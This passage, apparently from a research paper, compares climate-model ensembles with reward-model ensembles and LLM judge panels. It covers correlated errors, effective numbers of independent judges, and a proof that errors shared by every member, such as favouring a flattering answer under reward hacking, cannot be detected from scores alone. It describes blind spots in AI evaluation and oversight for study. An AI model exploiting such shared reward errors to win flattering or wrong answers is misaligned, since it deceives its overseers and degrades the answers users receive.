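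Stainforth and colleagues illustrate the problem with 408 versions of a single climate model. When carbon dioxide doubled, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from −28% to +20%. Results in experiments of this kind tend to cluster near that of the original model, because many changes to the settings make little difference. The peak of the histogram therefore reflects how the programmers built the model. Stainforth and colleagues would report only the range, which they call "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty" and expect further exploration to widen. Stainforth (2024) still presented ensembles in these terms seventeen years later.

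The general position, which philosophers call possibilism, is that a model's result shows that something could happen but not how probable it is. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, argue that the available theory and evidence basically rule out probability distributions for the future climate. They consider imprecise probabilities, which give a range instead of a single figure, but prefer to describe what is possible.

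Possibilism supports only half of the rule that a system should ask a human when the members of a reward ensemble disagree and proceed when they agree. If one member gives an answer a very low score, the answer may be bad, and a cautious system shouldn't dismiss that possibility, so asking a human makes sense. But if all members give similar scores, the narrow range is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, so it doesn't justify proceeding.

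### Dethier's reply

The philosopher Corey Dethier's reply, in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023), depends on an account of statistics in which random sampling is useful but not essential. A surveyor who measures a distance ten times does not draw the readings from a population, but can still average them and state a margin of error, given good evidence of how the instrument's errors behave. Statisticians call the assumed relation between the readings and the true value a statistical model. Random sampling makes that model easy to justify. Without it, the surveyor has to justify the model another way, for example by testing the instrument on known lengths.

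By this standard, a set of climate models may count as a sample when scientists can justify a statistical model that links the set's results to the real climate. The truth-centred and exchangeable readings are two such statistical models, and the evidence favours the exchangeable one. Bias in an ensemble is then a practical difficulty, which scientists can allow for if they know how the ensemble differs from a random sample. If they don't know, the inference fails because they lack that knowledge, not because the models weren't drawn at random.

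Dethier's main example is attribution, the study of how much of the observed warming people have caused. In simplified form, scientists fit the equation

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + natural variation

Y is the observed pattern of temperature change across the globe and up through the atmosphere. Each X is the pattern that one cause would produce, called its fingerprint, and each β is that cause's share of the warming. For instance, greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere, a pattern that a brighter sun would not produce. If the β for greenhouse gases is 0.95, they account for 95% of the warming.

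The fingerprints come from climate models. If models show only what is possible, this method can show only that people may have contributed to warming, and Dethier takes this as a reason to reject possibilism. A possibilist could answer that individual models are evidence about the real world but the spread between them is not. But ordinary regression treats the fingerprints as exact, which tends to make the estimated shares too small. Newer methods use the spread between models to estimate the error in each fingerprint, and Dethier reports that their results are more accurate and reliable. A possibilist could instead apply the restriction only to forecasts. However, scientists routinely use attribution results to forecast warming, so the possibilist would have to explain why models may contribute to a probability through attribution results but not directly.

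Dethier also argues that listing possibilities without probabilities understates what scientists know, though probabilities from an ensemble may overstate it. A planner with only one model's forecast would in effect give it a probability of 100%, and even a flawed distribution is usually better. If the final advice should be vague, scientists can make it vague at the end, just as they round a result after a calculation rather than at every step.

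His last argument is that someone who reports only the outcomes that models have produced will often leave out severe ones. Even if models were random draws, scientists would need 14 of them for an even chance that at least one showed a severe outcome with a 5% probability, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 51%. A fitted distribution, by contrast, gives such an outcome some probability, and scientists can widen the distribution if they know that the ensemble is too narrow. Reward ensembles typically have five members, which would give only a 23% chance of seeing a 5% outcome.

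This reply defeats possibilism as a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular ensemble should be interpreted probabilistically. Its best example is attribution, which concerns warming that has already happened, so scientists can check their methods against data. Dethier accepts that extrapolating from past performance is dubious in climate science and that some results may support only claims about possibility. The remaining dispute is largely about how much evidence a forecast needs before anyone assigns it a probability.

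Developers who want to treat reward models as a sample face the same demand. They have to define the target, such as the verdict of a large pool of careful raters. They then need outputs for which they know that verdict, so they can test whether it behaves like another member's score or lies well outside the spread. They also need a reason to expect the same relation on the outputs that best-of-n or reinforcement learning selects, which may differ from the tested ones as much as a much warmer climate differs from today's. Developers have a large advantage over climate scientists because they can show people a new output immediately, while nobody can yet measure the climate of 2100.

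### What random seeds sample

Reward ensembles are often random samples. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, so the five are a random sample of all the reward models their procedure could produce from the same pretrained model and comparisons. Ordinary statistics therefore applies. If all five score answer A above answer B, we can be 95% confident that at least 55% of all possible training runs would produce a model that does the same.

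That conclusion is about training runs. Someone who weighs a parcel five times on a scale set 200 grams too high also gets a random sample of the scale's readings, but their average will still be about 200 grams too high. The share of runs that prefer A equals the probability that A is better only if training produces each reward function about as often as that function is probable given the evidence. Drawing the runs at random gives no reason to think it does.

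A developer can widen the population by varying more than the seed, for instance by starting some members from Gemma and others from Llama. But an ensemble of judges from several companies is again an ensemble of opportunity. Its members are the companies' best guesses, and its range depends on which companies release models. The collection is broader than a set of models that differ only by seed, but it is no longer a real sample from a population.

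Jebeile and Crucifix discuss a middle way, in which each climate model would be a combination of interchangeable modules, such as an ocean and an atmosphere, and a program could assemble models from a list of parts. This would be much easier with reward models. Four pretrained models, three pools of raters and two theories of how people choose would give 24 combinations, and a developer could train all of them or a random sample. The developer would still have to decide what goes on the list. If it contained three nearly identical pretrained models and one very different one, most of the ensemble would be built from the three similar ones.

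### The Bayesian reading of deep ensembles

There is a stronger argument for ensembles that differ only in their seeds, and it comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability for each setting of a model's parameters before seeing any data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that fit. To predict a choice, the Bayesian averages over all the settings w:

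P(choice | data) = sum over w of P(choice | w) × P(w | data)

If an ensemble's members were draws from the posterior, the second premise would hold by construction, at least for someone who accepted the prior.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a large neural network. The case for deep ensembles, sets of networks trained from different random starting points, is that they approximate it well. The settings that fit the data usually lie in many separate regions. Predictions tend to be similar within one region, so a method that explores a single region thoroughly finds little variety. Training runs with different starting points tend to end in different regions, so five members may cover more of the range of good predictions than thousands of settings close to one solution.

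In one simple case, the trained members of an ensemble are exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. In this case, a model's score is a weighted sum of features, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, with the same width for every weight. Each member starts with weights drawn from this prior and is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, until it fits noise-free data perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain. Bayes' rule likewise fixes the weights in those directions and leaves the prior unchanged in the others. If the data are noisy, a developer can still get exact draws by adding suitable noise to each member's training targets and a suitable penalty that pulls each member back towards its own starting weights.

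The match depends on the starting weights having the same distribution as the prior. Engineers normally choose starting weights to keep training stable, and have no reason to make them represent what people might value.

### When accuracy and confidence always coincide

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a reward model scores an answer on two features, accuracy (a) and confident tone (t):

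r = w_a × a + w_t × t

In the training comparisons, every answer is either accurate and confident (a = t = 1) or inaccurate and hesitant (a = t = 0), and people choose the accurate, confident one 88% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the two weights must add up to 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit the data perfectly, and so do 2 and 0, or 0 and 2.

At each training step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The two features always have the same value, so both weights change by the same amount. Their sum moves to 2, while their difference, w_a − w_t, keeps its initial value.

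Suppose the starting weights are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, and that spread remains across the trained members. A Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 starts with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, for the difference. The data give no information about the difference, so the Bayesian's standard deviation for it stays at 1.41.

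Now the system has to compare an accurate but hesitant answer, which scores w_a, with a confident error, which scores w_t. The ranges here extend one standard deviation either side of the average:

| | Ensemble | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the accurate, hesitant answer | 1 ± 0.007 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| Score of the confident error | 1 ± 0.007 | 1 ± 0.71 |
| Difference between the two scores | 0 ± 0.014 | 0 ± 1.41 |
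| Predicted chance that a person prefers the accurate answer | 49.6% to 50.4% | 20% to 80% |

The ensemble's members make nearly identical predictions that people would be indifferent between the two answers, although the training data contain no information about that choice. A system that refers a choice to a human only when the members' predictions differ would not refer this one.

The usual ways of improving an ensemble don't help here. More comparisons of the same kind determine the sum more precisely but don't affect the difference. Resampling fails too, because accuracy and tone coincide in every subset of the data. Using a thousand members would only give a more accurate estimate of the 0.014 spread. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero during training, makes the problem worse because it also shrinks the difference.

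Real ensembles are more complicated than this. Their members may learn different features, and many small weights can add up. In a final layer with 4,096 inputs of size about 1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 give initial scores with a standard deviation of 0.64. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues built from separate pretraining runs often gave different responses the top score, so the spread isn't always negligible. But where the data provide no evidence, the size of the spread depends on engineering choices, and a developer can't tell from the spread alone whether it is far too small or about right.

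### Adding a random prior

Randomised prior functions are a partial repair. The developer gives each member a second network with random weights, which training never changes, and adds its output to that of the ordinary network:

score of member k = trainable network fₖ(x) + β × fixed random network pₖ(x)

Training adjusts only fₖ to make the total fit the comparisons. On the training data, fₖ learns to compensate for what pₖ adds. Training does not force it to compensate on unfamiliar outputs, so differences between the fixed networks pₖ can show up there as disagreement.

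In the example of accuracy and tone, suppose the fixed weights have a standard deviation of 1, β is 1, and the trainable weights start close to zero. One member might draw fixed weights of 0.9 for accuracy and −0.6 for tone, which sum to 0.3. Training adds 0.85 to each to bring the sum to 2, so the final weights are 1.75 and 0.25. Another member might draw −0.4 and 0.8, and end with 0.4 and 1.6. Both fit the training data perfectly, but the first scores the accurate, hesitant answer much higher than the confident error, while the second scores the confident error higher. Across many members, the difference between the two weights has a standard deviation of 1.41, as it does for the Bayesian, so the system would ask a human.

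The repair is exact in this example because the model is linear. In a deep network, the trainable part may cancel some of the random part on outputs it never saw in training, or fail to cancel it on familiar ones. The spread therefore depends on the design of both networks. Members can disagree only about features that the networks can represent. If the pretrained model barely represents whether a medical claim is true, random weights on top of it won't produce much disagreement about truth.

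The question of who chooses the prior remains. With β at 0.1 the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.14, and with β at 10 it would be 14. All three ensembles fit the training data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The falling ice example had the same problem. Knutti and colleagues observe that there is no absolute measure of distance between climate models, so scientists can define an even spread of models only relative to a quantity they have picked.

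The prior also affects which quality the ensemble weights more heavily on average. Using random networks as the prior amounts to assuming that accuracy and confident tone are equally likely to be what people value, which hardly anyone believes. If a developer instead expected a weight of about 1 on accuracy and 0 on tone, with the same standard deviations as before, the average weights after training would be 1.5 and 0.5. The probability that accuracy matters more than tone would rise from 50% to 76%. That increase would come entirely from the developer's opinion about what people value. Checking that opinion would require showing raters answers that are accurate but hesitant, or confident but wrong.

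## How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

The third premise was that the errors of an ensemble's members are independent enough that each member adds information. Real ensembles fall between complete duplication and full independence, and both climate scientists and AI researchers have tried to measure how independent the members are.

### Models that ought to agree

In probability theory, two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, that is, if P(A | B) = P(A). The outputs of good models can't be independent in this sense, because they should all be close to the same truth. If an accurate thermometer reads 20°C, another accurate one in the same room will also read about 20°C, and this agreement isn't a fault in either.

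Abramowitz and colleagues therefore want climate models to be independent only where observations are too weak to show which approach is right. Every model should use the same well-tested equations for the motion of air, but models should differ in how they approximate clouds that are too small to simulate directly. It is hard to tell from the results whether they do. Two models may treat clouds quite differently and still produce the same climate, because the rest of each model is insensitive to clouds or an error elsewhere cancels the difference.

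Climate scientists judge how independent models are either by the code they share or by how far apart their results are. Shared code is hard to trace because modelling centres often don't publish their code. Annan and Hargreaves point out that if two models give similar results because both are accurate, a rule that gives less weight to similar models discounts good evidence.

Annan and Hargreaves propose using conditional independence. A and B are independent given S if P(A | B and S) = P(A | S), so that someone who already knows S can't predict A any better by learning B. If S is the truth, the models' errors must be unrelated. This is the truth-centred reading, which the climate evidence contradicts. They instead let S be the results of the whole ensemble with the models' names removed.

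Suppose a researcher must guess which of 24 unlabelled climate maps came from a model called CSIRO3.0. Without further information, each map has a probability of about 0.04. The researcher then sees the map from a later version, CSIRO3.5, and gives more probability to the maps that resemble it. Annan and Hargreaves tried this strategy on nine pairs of models, each pair from a single institute, and the correct map typically received a probability of 0.09, so those pairs are not independent. They would still be independent for a researcher who didn't know the models were connected, because this definition of independence depends on what a person knows.

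For reward models, S can be the verdict of many careful raters on the same output. The practical question is then whether one member's errors help predict another's.

### Family trees of climate models

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was. The groups matched many of the models' real relationships, such as coming from the same institution, sharing an atmospheric component or being versions of the same model. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used code to trace the ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families. Members of the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties, according to Stanley's (2023) summary, *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*.

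Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, counted how many of four components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of climate models shared. The more components two models shared, the closer their results were, and the effect of even one shared component was generally visible in both the average climate and projected changes. Boé could not establish that any component mattered more than the others. The study used version numbers to decide whether two components were the same, but Abramowitz and colleagues caution that modelling centres probably don't number their versions consistently.

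Models can share an error without sharing code. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt notes in *Model Independence Day* (2018) that two teams can build entirely separate models on the same false assumption about the world. A family tree based on code would show the models as unrelated.

Comparing the models' errors can reveal both kinds of dependence. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloudiness and wind, for 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for each quantity and calculated an effective number of models, which would be 24 if the maps were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. The effective number was between three and four, but it rose to between 7.5 and 9 after they removed the part of each map that matched the models' average error.

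Near-duplicates explained little of this. Leaving out six models that had a close relative in the ensemble raised the effective number by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler also estimated that a 25th model would add only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% for an independent one.

Annan and Hargreaves object that such numbers would imply too much confidence. If the ensemble contained eight independent models, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight missed on the same side would be 1 in 128. The models' full range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then contain the truth with 99% confidence. They don't find that believable, given the limitations that all climate models share. The objection is strongest against the higher estimate, because Pennell and Reichler reached it by removing the models' common error, which could put every model on the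 same side of the truth. With three or four independent models, the chance of missing on the same side would be between 1 in 4 and 1 in 8.

### Independence or a narrower spread

The spread between models does not always shrink as they improve. The likely range for climate sensitivity widened from 2.1–4.7°C in CMIP's fifth phase to 1.8–5.6°C in its sixth, although the newer models represented more processes in more detail. In *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, the philosophers Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) argue that this is not a sign of failure, because each added process brings in uncertainty that earlier models left out. A narrower spread may only mean that teams have copied code from one another or hesitate to publish a result far from the consensus.

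Jebeile and Barberousse borrow an analogy from Gab Abramowitz. Several people are climbing a mountain, and someone estimates where the summit is by averaging their positions. The average misses the summit if all the climbers are near it but on the same slope, yet it can be very close if they are further away but on all sides. Jebeile and Barberousse conclude that independence between models matters more than agreement for an accurate average.

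Dependence among models is not always harmful. Climate models all rely on the same fundamental physics, which is no cause for worry, but an approximation that one centre devised and others copied is risky. Dependence among reward models also has to be judged case by case. A shared preference for correct arithmetic does no harm to an ensemble, but a shared preference for long answers over short ones does.

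### The effective number

A short calculation shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose that k members score an output, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average contains k terms for the members themselves and k(k − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average's error = (1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

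For n independent members it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, the effective number is k, and if r is 1, it is 1. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between members but not the error they share.

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 |
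|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 2 |

With a correlation of only 0.2 between members, a hundred of them provide less information than five independent ones. The exchangeable reading of climate ensembles implies a correlation of 0.5, in which case an ensemble of any size provides no more information than two independent models.

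Pennell and Reichler's figures of three to four and 7.5 come from a different formula. When every pair of models has the same correlation, their formula reduces to k / (1 + (k − 1)r²), which gives a larger result because r² is smaller than r. For 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6, while the formula above gives 1.9. Their formula measures the variety of error patterns in the ensemble, while the formula above measures how much averaging improves accuracy. Effective numbers from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same method.

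### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to language models acting as judges. The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, language inference, a judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the majority's.

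The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18. By the formula, adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, with the same individual error rates on easy, medium and hard items, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

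The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer, so they would have been right on nearly 100% of their unanimous items. The panel's unanimity was still informative, because its majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items. A system that referred every item with at least one dissent to a human would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have referred 68% of the items and missed the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous.

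Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. On the most contested items, the majority label may just be the more popular reading, so a judge that disagrees with it isn't clearly wrong. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made it slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

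The result also held for preference judgments, which are closer to what reward models do. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test in which one response in each pair is known to be better, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The panel chose the better response 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and the 99.5% predicted for a panel of independent judges.

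For comparison, Kohli estimated that labels from ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate is rougher than the one for the judges because it draws ten labels per item from the pool of 100 and treats the people as interchangeable. People also fall well short of ten, mainly because some items mislead or divide most readers.

Better ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The stable methods that Kohli tried, including one that weights judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

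### Do better models err more independently?

All nine of Kohli's judges are older than today's leading models, so the exact figures may have changed. There is some evidence that the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%.

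Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection. Kim and colleagues also report that Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work using a different similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

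Random guessing is too low a baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who never met may fall for the same trick question. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will also tend to agree on the right one and appear to share an error. These effects could account for part of the pattern. But if all the members of an ensemble choose the same tempting wrong answer, that is a problem whatever the cause of their agreement.

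*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at the most extreme cases, the 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 language models got wrong. The models often chose different wrong answers, but all 37 chose the same one on one question, and 36 chose the same one on each of six others. The study also arranged the models in a tree by the similarity of their errors, much as Masson and Knutti did with climate models.

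### The lineages of reward models

A reward model derives from at least three sources: the pretrained model it starts from, the comparisons it learns from, and the people or AI systems that judged those comparisons. Two reward models with different names can share any of these.

Christian and colleagues studied how the pretrained model influences ten leading reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. In an earlier study, the group had the reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about values. The choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how differently pairs of reward models ranked the words.

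The new study examines those differences using word lists in which psychologists have marked terms of "agency", such as success and skill, and terms of "communion", such as love and friendship. Over 27 versions of a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference is one of degree, since the ten top-scoring words for the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The averages for the Gemma-based models were five and zero.

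Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models gave to these words before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both, with identical data and settings, and found that the leanings were durable across two datasets and different amounts of data. Reward models usually score paragraphs rather than one-word answers, so these experiments don't show how much the leanings matter in ordinary use. But they do show that preference training can leave much of the pretrained model's influence in place. Ensemble members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share a pretrained model, so they all inherit the same leanings.

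Reward models can also share errors because they were trained on the same comparisons. If a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model learn from the same 77,000 comparisons, they start from different pretrained models but learn the same raters' mistakes. If a language model wrote the labels, both learn that model's errors. Even an ensemble built from five companies' pretrained models could therefore reflect only one labeller's opinion on some questions.

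AI-written labels can also make correlated errors harder to measure. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, the newer version of the benchmark, because some of its official answers come from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. If a judge makes the same mistake as those two models, the benchmark counts the mistake as correct, so the estimated correlation between errors leaves out some of the errors that matter most.

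### Disagreement that comes from the makers

Combining lineages makes an ensemble more varied, but it is less clear what the added disagreement measures. Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models differ on whether freedom is more important than love because Google and Meta trained their models on different text and in different ways. Neither company was trying to represent a range of reasonable opinions about freedom, so the difference doesn't show that the question is hard, as a disagreement between two people might.

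Lasting disagreement still suggests that the comparisons left the question open, because training would otherwise have brought the reward models together. But the size of the disagreement also depends on how many members the developer builds on each pretrained model. Suppose that every Gemma-based member gives a response a centred score of 1 and every Llama-based member gives it −1. With five members of each kind, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.05. With nine Gemma-based members and one Llama-based member, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Although the evidence about freedom and love is the same in both cases, a system that asked a human whenever the standard deviation passed 1 would ask only in the first.

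If Google and Meta made the same choice, their models may also agree on a question that deeply divides people. Kohli's data allow a rough check of whether models and people are divided on the same questions. Across the language-inference items, the correlation between how divided the judges were and how divided the 100 people were was 0.30. Items that split the judges tended to split people too, but the judges' disagreement was a poor guide to which items divided people.

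## Errors that every model in the ensemble shares

The fourth premise was that an ensemble's members are right wherever they all agree. Wendy Parker examined the same idea for climate models in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). The idea is popular among climate scientists. For *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton searched six leading journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence. In one of their examples, 18 of 19 models projected more drought in the southwestern United States.

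### What follows from agreement

Parker points out that inferring from climate models' agreement that a projection is probably true requires assuming that at least one of the models is probably right about it. If one is right and all agree, then all are right. A scientist could defend the assumption by showing that the ensemble covers the plausible ways of modelling the climate, but an ensemble of opportunity doesn't cover them all. The models' past success is also weak support for the assumption, because the record is short, covers a different climate from the one in the projection, and includes data that modellers used to tune their models.

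A more modest inference, that agreement should greatly increase our confidence whatever it was before, holds only if the models would be much less likely to agree on the projection if it were false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50% and each of five models is right 80% of the time. Support from one model raises the probability to 80%. Support from all five raises it to 99.9% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 80% if they always err together. Climate models share approximations and gaps, and Parker finds no good argument that their errors are close enough to independent.

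Agreement might also make the evidence more secure, meaning less likely to fail if one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. A second model can act as a backup only if it avoids the doubtful assumption and would be good evidence by itself. Models that leave out the same process can't back each other up if that process turns out to matter.

Parker concludes that none of these inferences is justified for interesting projections from present climate models. The projections may still be true, and scientists may have other reasons to believe them, such as basic physics.

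### Two defences of agreement

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defends agreement among models as evidence by examining their contents as well as their results. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) discusses 58 simulations of the twentieth century by 14 climate models that included greenhouse gases. Their average matched the observed warming of about 0.8°C. Another 19 simulations, by five models with only natural causes such as volcanoes, came out too cool. The 14 models treat clouds and ocean mixing differently, and each treatment has some observational support of its own. They share the physics of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which laboratory experiments have supported since the nineteenth century. Lloyd argues that when the result stays correct despite changes to everything else, we have good reason to believe that the shared part describes a real cause.

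This is a strong argument, but Lloyd applies it to the causes of past warming, so it doesn't directly conflict with Parker's conclusion about projections. Lloyd's argument is also hard to apply to reward models. Lloyd can name what the climate models share and point to separate evidence for it. A developer whose reward models all favour an answer usually doesn't know which feature of the answer raises their scores, and can't test a network's weights one by one as a physicist tests assumptions.

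Winsberg (2018) argues in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* that a new result supports a hypothesis when it rules out a plausible alternative explanation for the earlier results. Suppose a simulation puts climate sensitivity above 2°C. The figure might be an artefact of the simulation's coarse grid, so scientists halve the grid spacing and run the simulation again. If the figure stays above 2°C, the grid is a much less likely explanation. They can then change how the simulation treats clouds, to test whether that explains the figure.

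Harris (2025) objects in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions, as they do about clouds. If the difference matters, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so the reliability of both can't explain why they agree. If the difference doesn't matter, they were bound to agree, and the second result adds no evidence.

Harris compares the two cases to a detective questioning people in two rooms. At most one person in Room A saw the murder. In Room B either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer. When a second person names the same suspect, the detective learns nothing in Room B but gains some evidence in Room A, provided the people there haven't colluded and don't share a bias. Harris accepts this and objects only that Winsberg's account can't explain it.

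When reward models differ only in their random seed, much of their agreement comes from their common training, so it is weak evidence that they are right. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, but only if those models have no common bias.

Winsberg's idea suggests a useful test. If every reward model in an ensemble favours a long answer, the developer can remove the padding, keep the content and score the answer again. If the scores hardly fall, length was not the reason. But the test works only for explanations someone has thought of, and the developer must know, independently of the scores, that the padding was worthless.

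### Two errors that climate models share

Much of the heaviest tropical rain falls in a band that lies mostly north of the equator in the Pacific. Climate models tend to produce a second, false band to the south. Tian (2020), in *The Double-ITCZ Bias in CMIP6 Models*, examined 75 models from three successive generations (24, 25 and 26 models) and found that this error had become only slightly smaller. The models also differed widely in how large the error was. Tian and Dong (2020), in *The double-ITCZ Bias in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 models*, add that the averages of the three generations had similar errors in tropical rainfall. A wide spread between models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will cancel when scientists average them.

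Climate models have also shared an error about the direction of change. Over recent decades, the eastern equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled, the former only slightly, while the models generally produced warming in both places. *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature* (2022) compared observations from 1979 to 2020 with large sets of simulations from 16 models, to see whether natural variation could explain the mismatch. In 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* announced the first simulation to reproduce the observed pattern, using a new kind of model that represents more of the physics directly. Scientists had known of the error for more than a decade from thermometer readings, without which they would have seen only that the models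 broadly agreed on warming.

### Shared and member-specific error

A short calculation shows why disagreement can't measure an error of this kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on an output into a part c that all members share and a part u that differs from member to member. For an output of true quality q,

score of member j = q + c + uⱼ

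Assume that c and the u's average zero and are unrelated to one another, and that every u has the same variance. Averaging the scores of J members leaves q and c untouched, and replaces the separate u's with their average. That average has variance Var(u)/J, so

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

To find the disagreement, subtract the ensemble's average score from each member's score. Both q and c cancel, and what remains is uⱼ minus the average u. Its variance is Var(u) − Var(u)/J, because each member's own u makes up part of the average. The expected disagreement is therefore

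expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared error c doesn't appear in this formula at all. Here are two ensembles of five members whose individual members are equally accurate:

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly member-specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error, Var(c) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the member-specific error, Var(u) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Error variance of one member | 1 | 1 |
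| Error variance of the average of 5 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Expected disagreement among 5 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Error variance of the average of 100 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The ensemble whose members disagree less is three times as risky, so a developer who chose between the two by agreement would pick the wrong one. Adding 95 members to that ensemble would hardly reduce its risk.

In practice, though, a system mostly compares outputs scored by one ensemble, and disagreement can still be informative there. An unfamiliar output might increase both the shared error and the models' individual errors, so a wide spread would also suggest a large shared error. The formulas assume no such link. Experiments are needed to test whether one exists, and the answer may differ between kinds of output.

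### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A better statistic than the spread can't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can identify a shared error. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Write each member's score for a response as true quality plus error, q + eⱼ.
2. Choose any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero across the responses to a prompt.
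3. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and every member's error is eⱼ − h.
4. In that world each score is (q + h) + (eⱼ − h), which is q + eⱼ, exactly as before.

Anything a developer could compute from the scores, including the average, the ranking and the disagreement, is the same in both worlds. But the shared error differs by h, which can be as large as we like. For each prompt, h has to average zero across responses only because adding the same constant to every response's value would not change which one wins.

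For example, three reward models might score a flattering answer and a plain one:

| | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| True quality in world 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared error in world 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True quality in world 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared error in world 2 | +1 | −1 |

The members give the same scores with the same small spread in both worlds, but they are nearly perfect in world 1 and all choose the worse answer in world 2. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about human choices had the same structure, because an observer sees only the combined result of two unknowns and can divide it between them in many ways.

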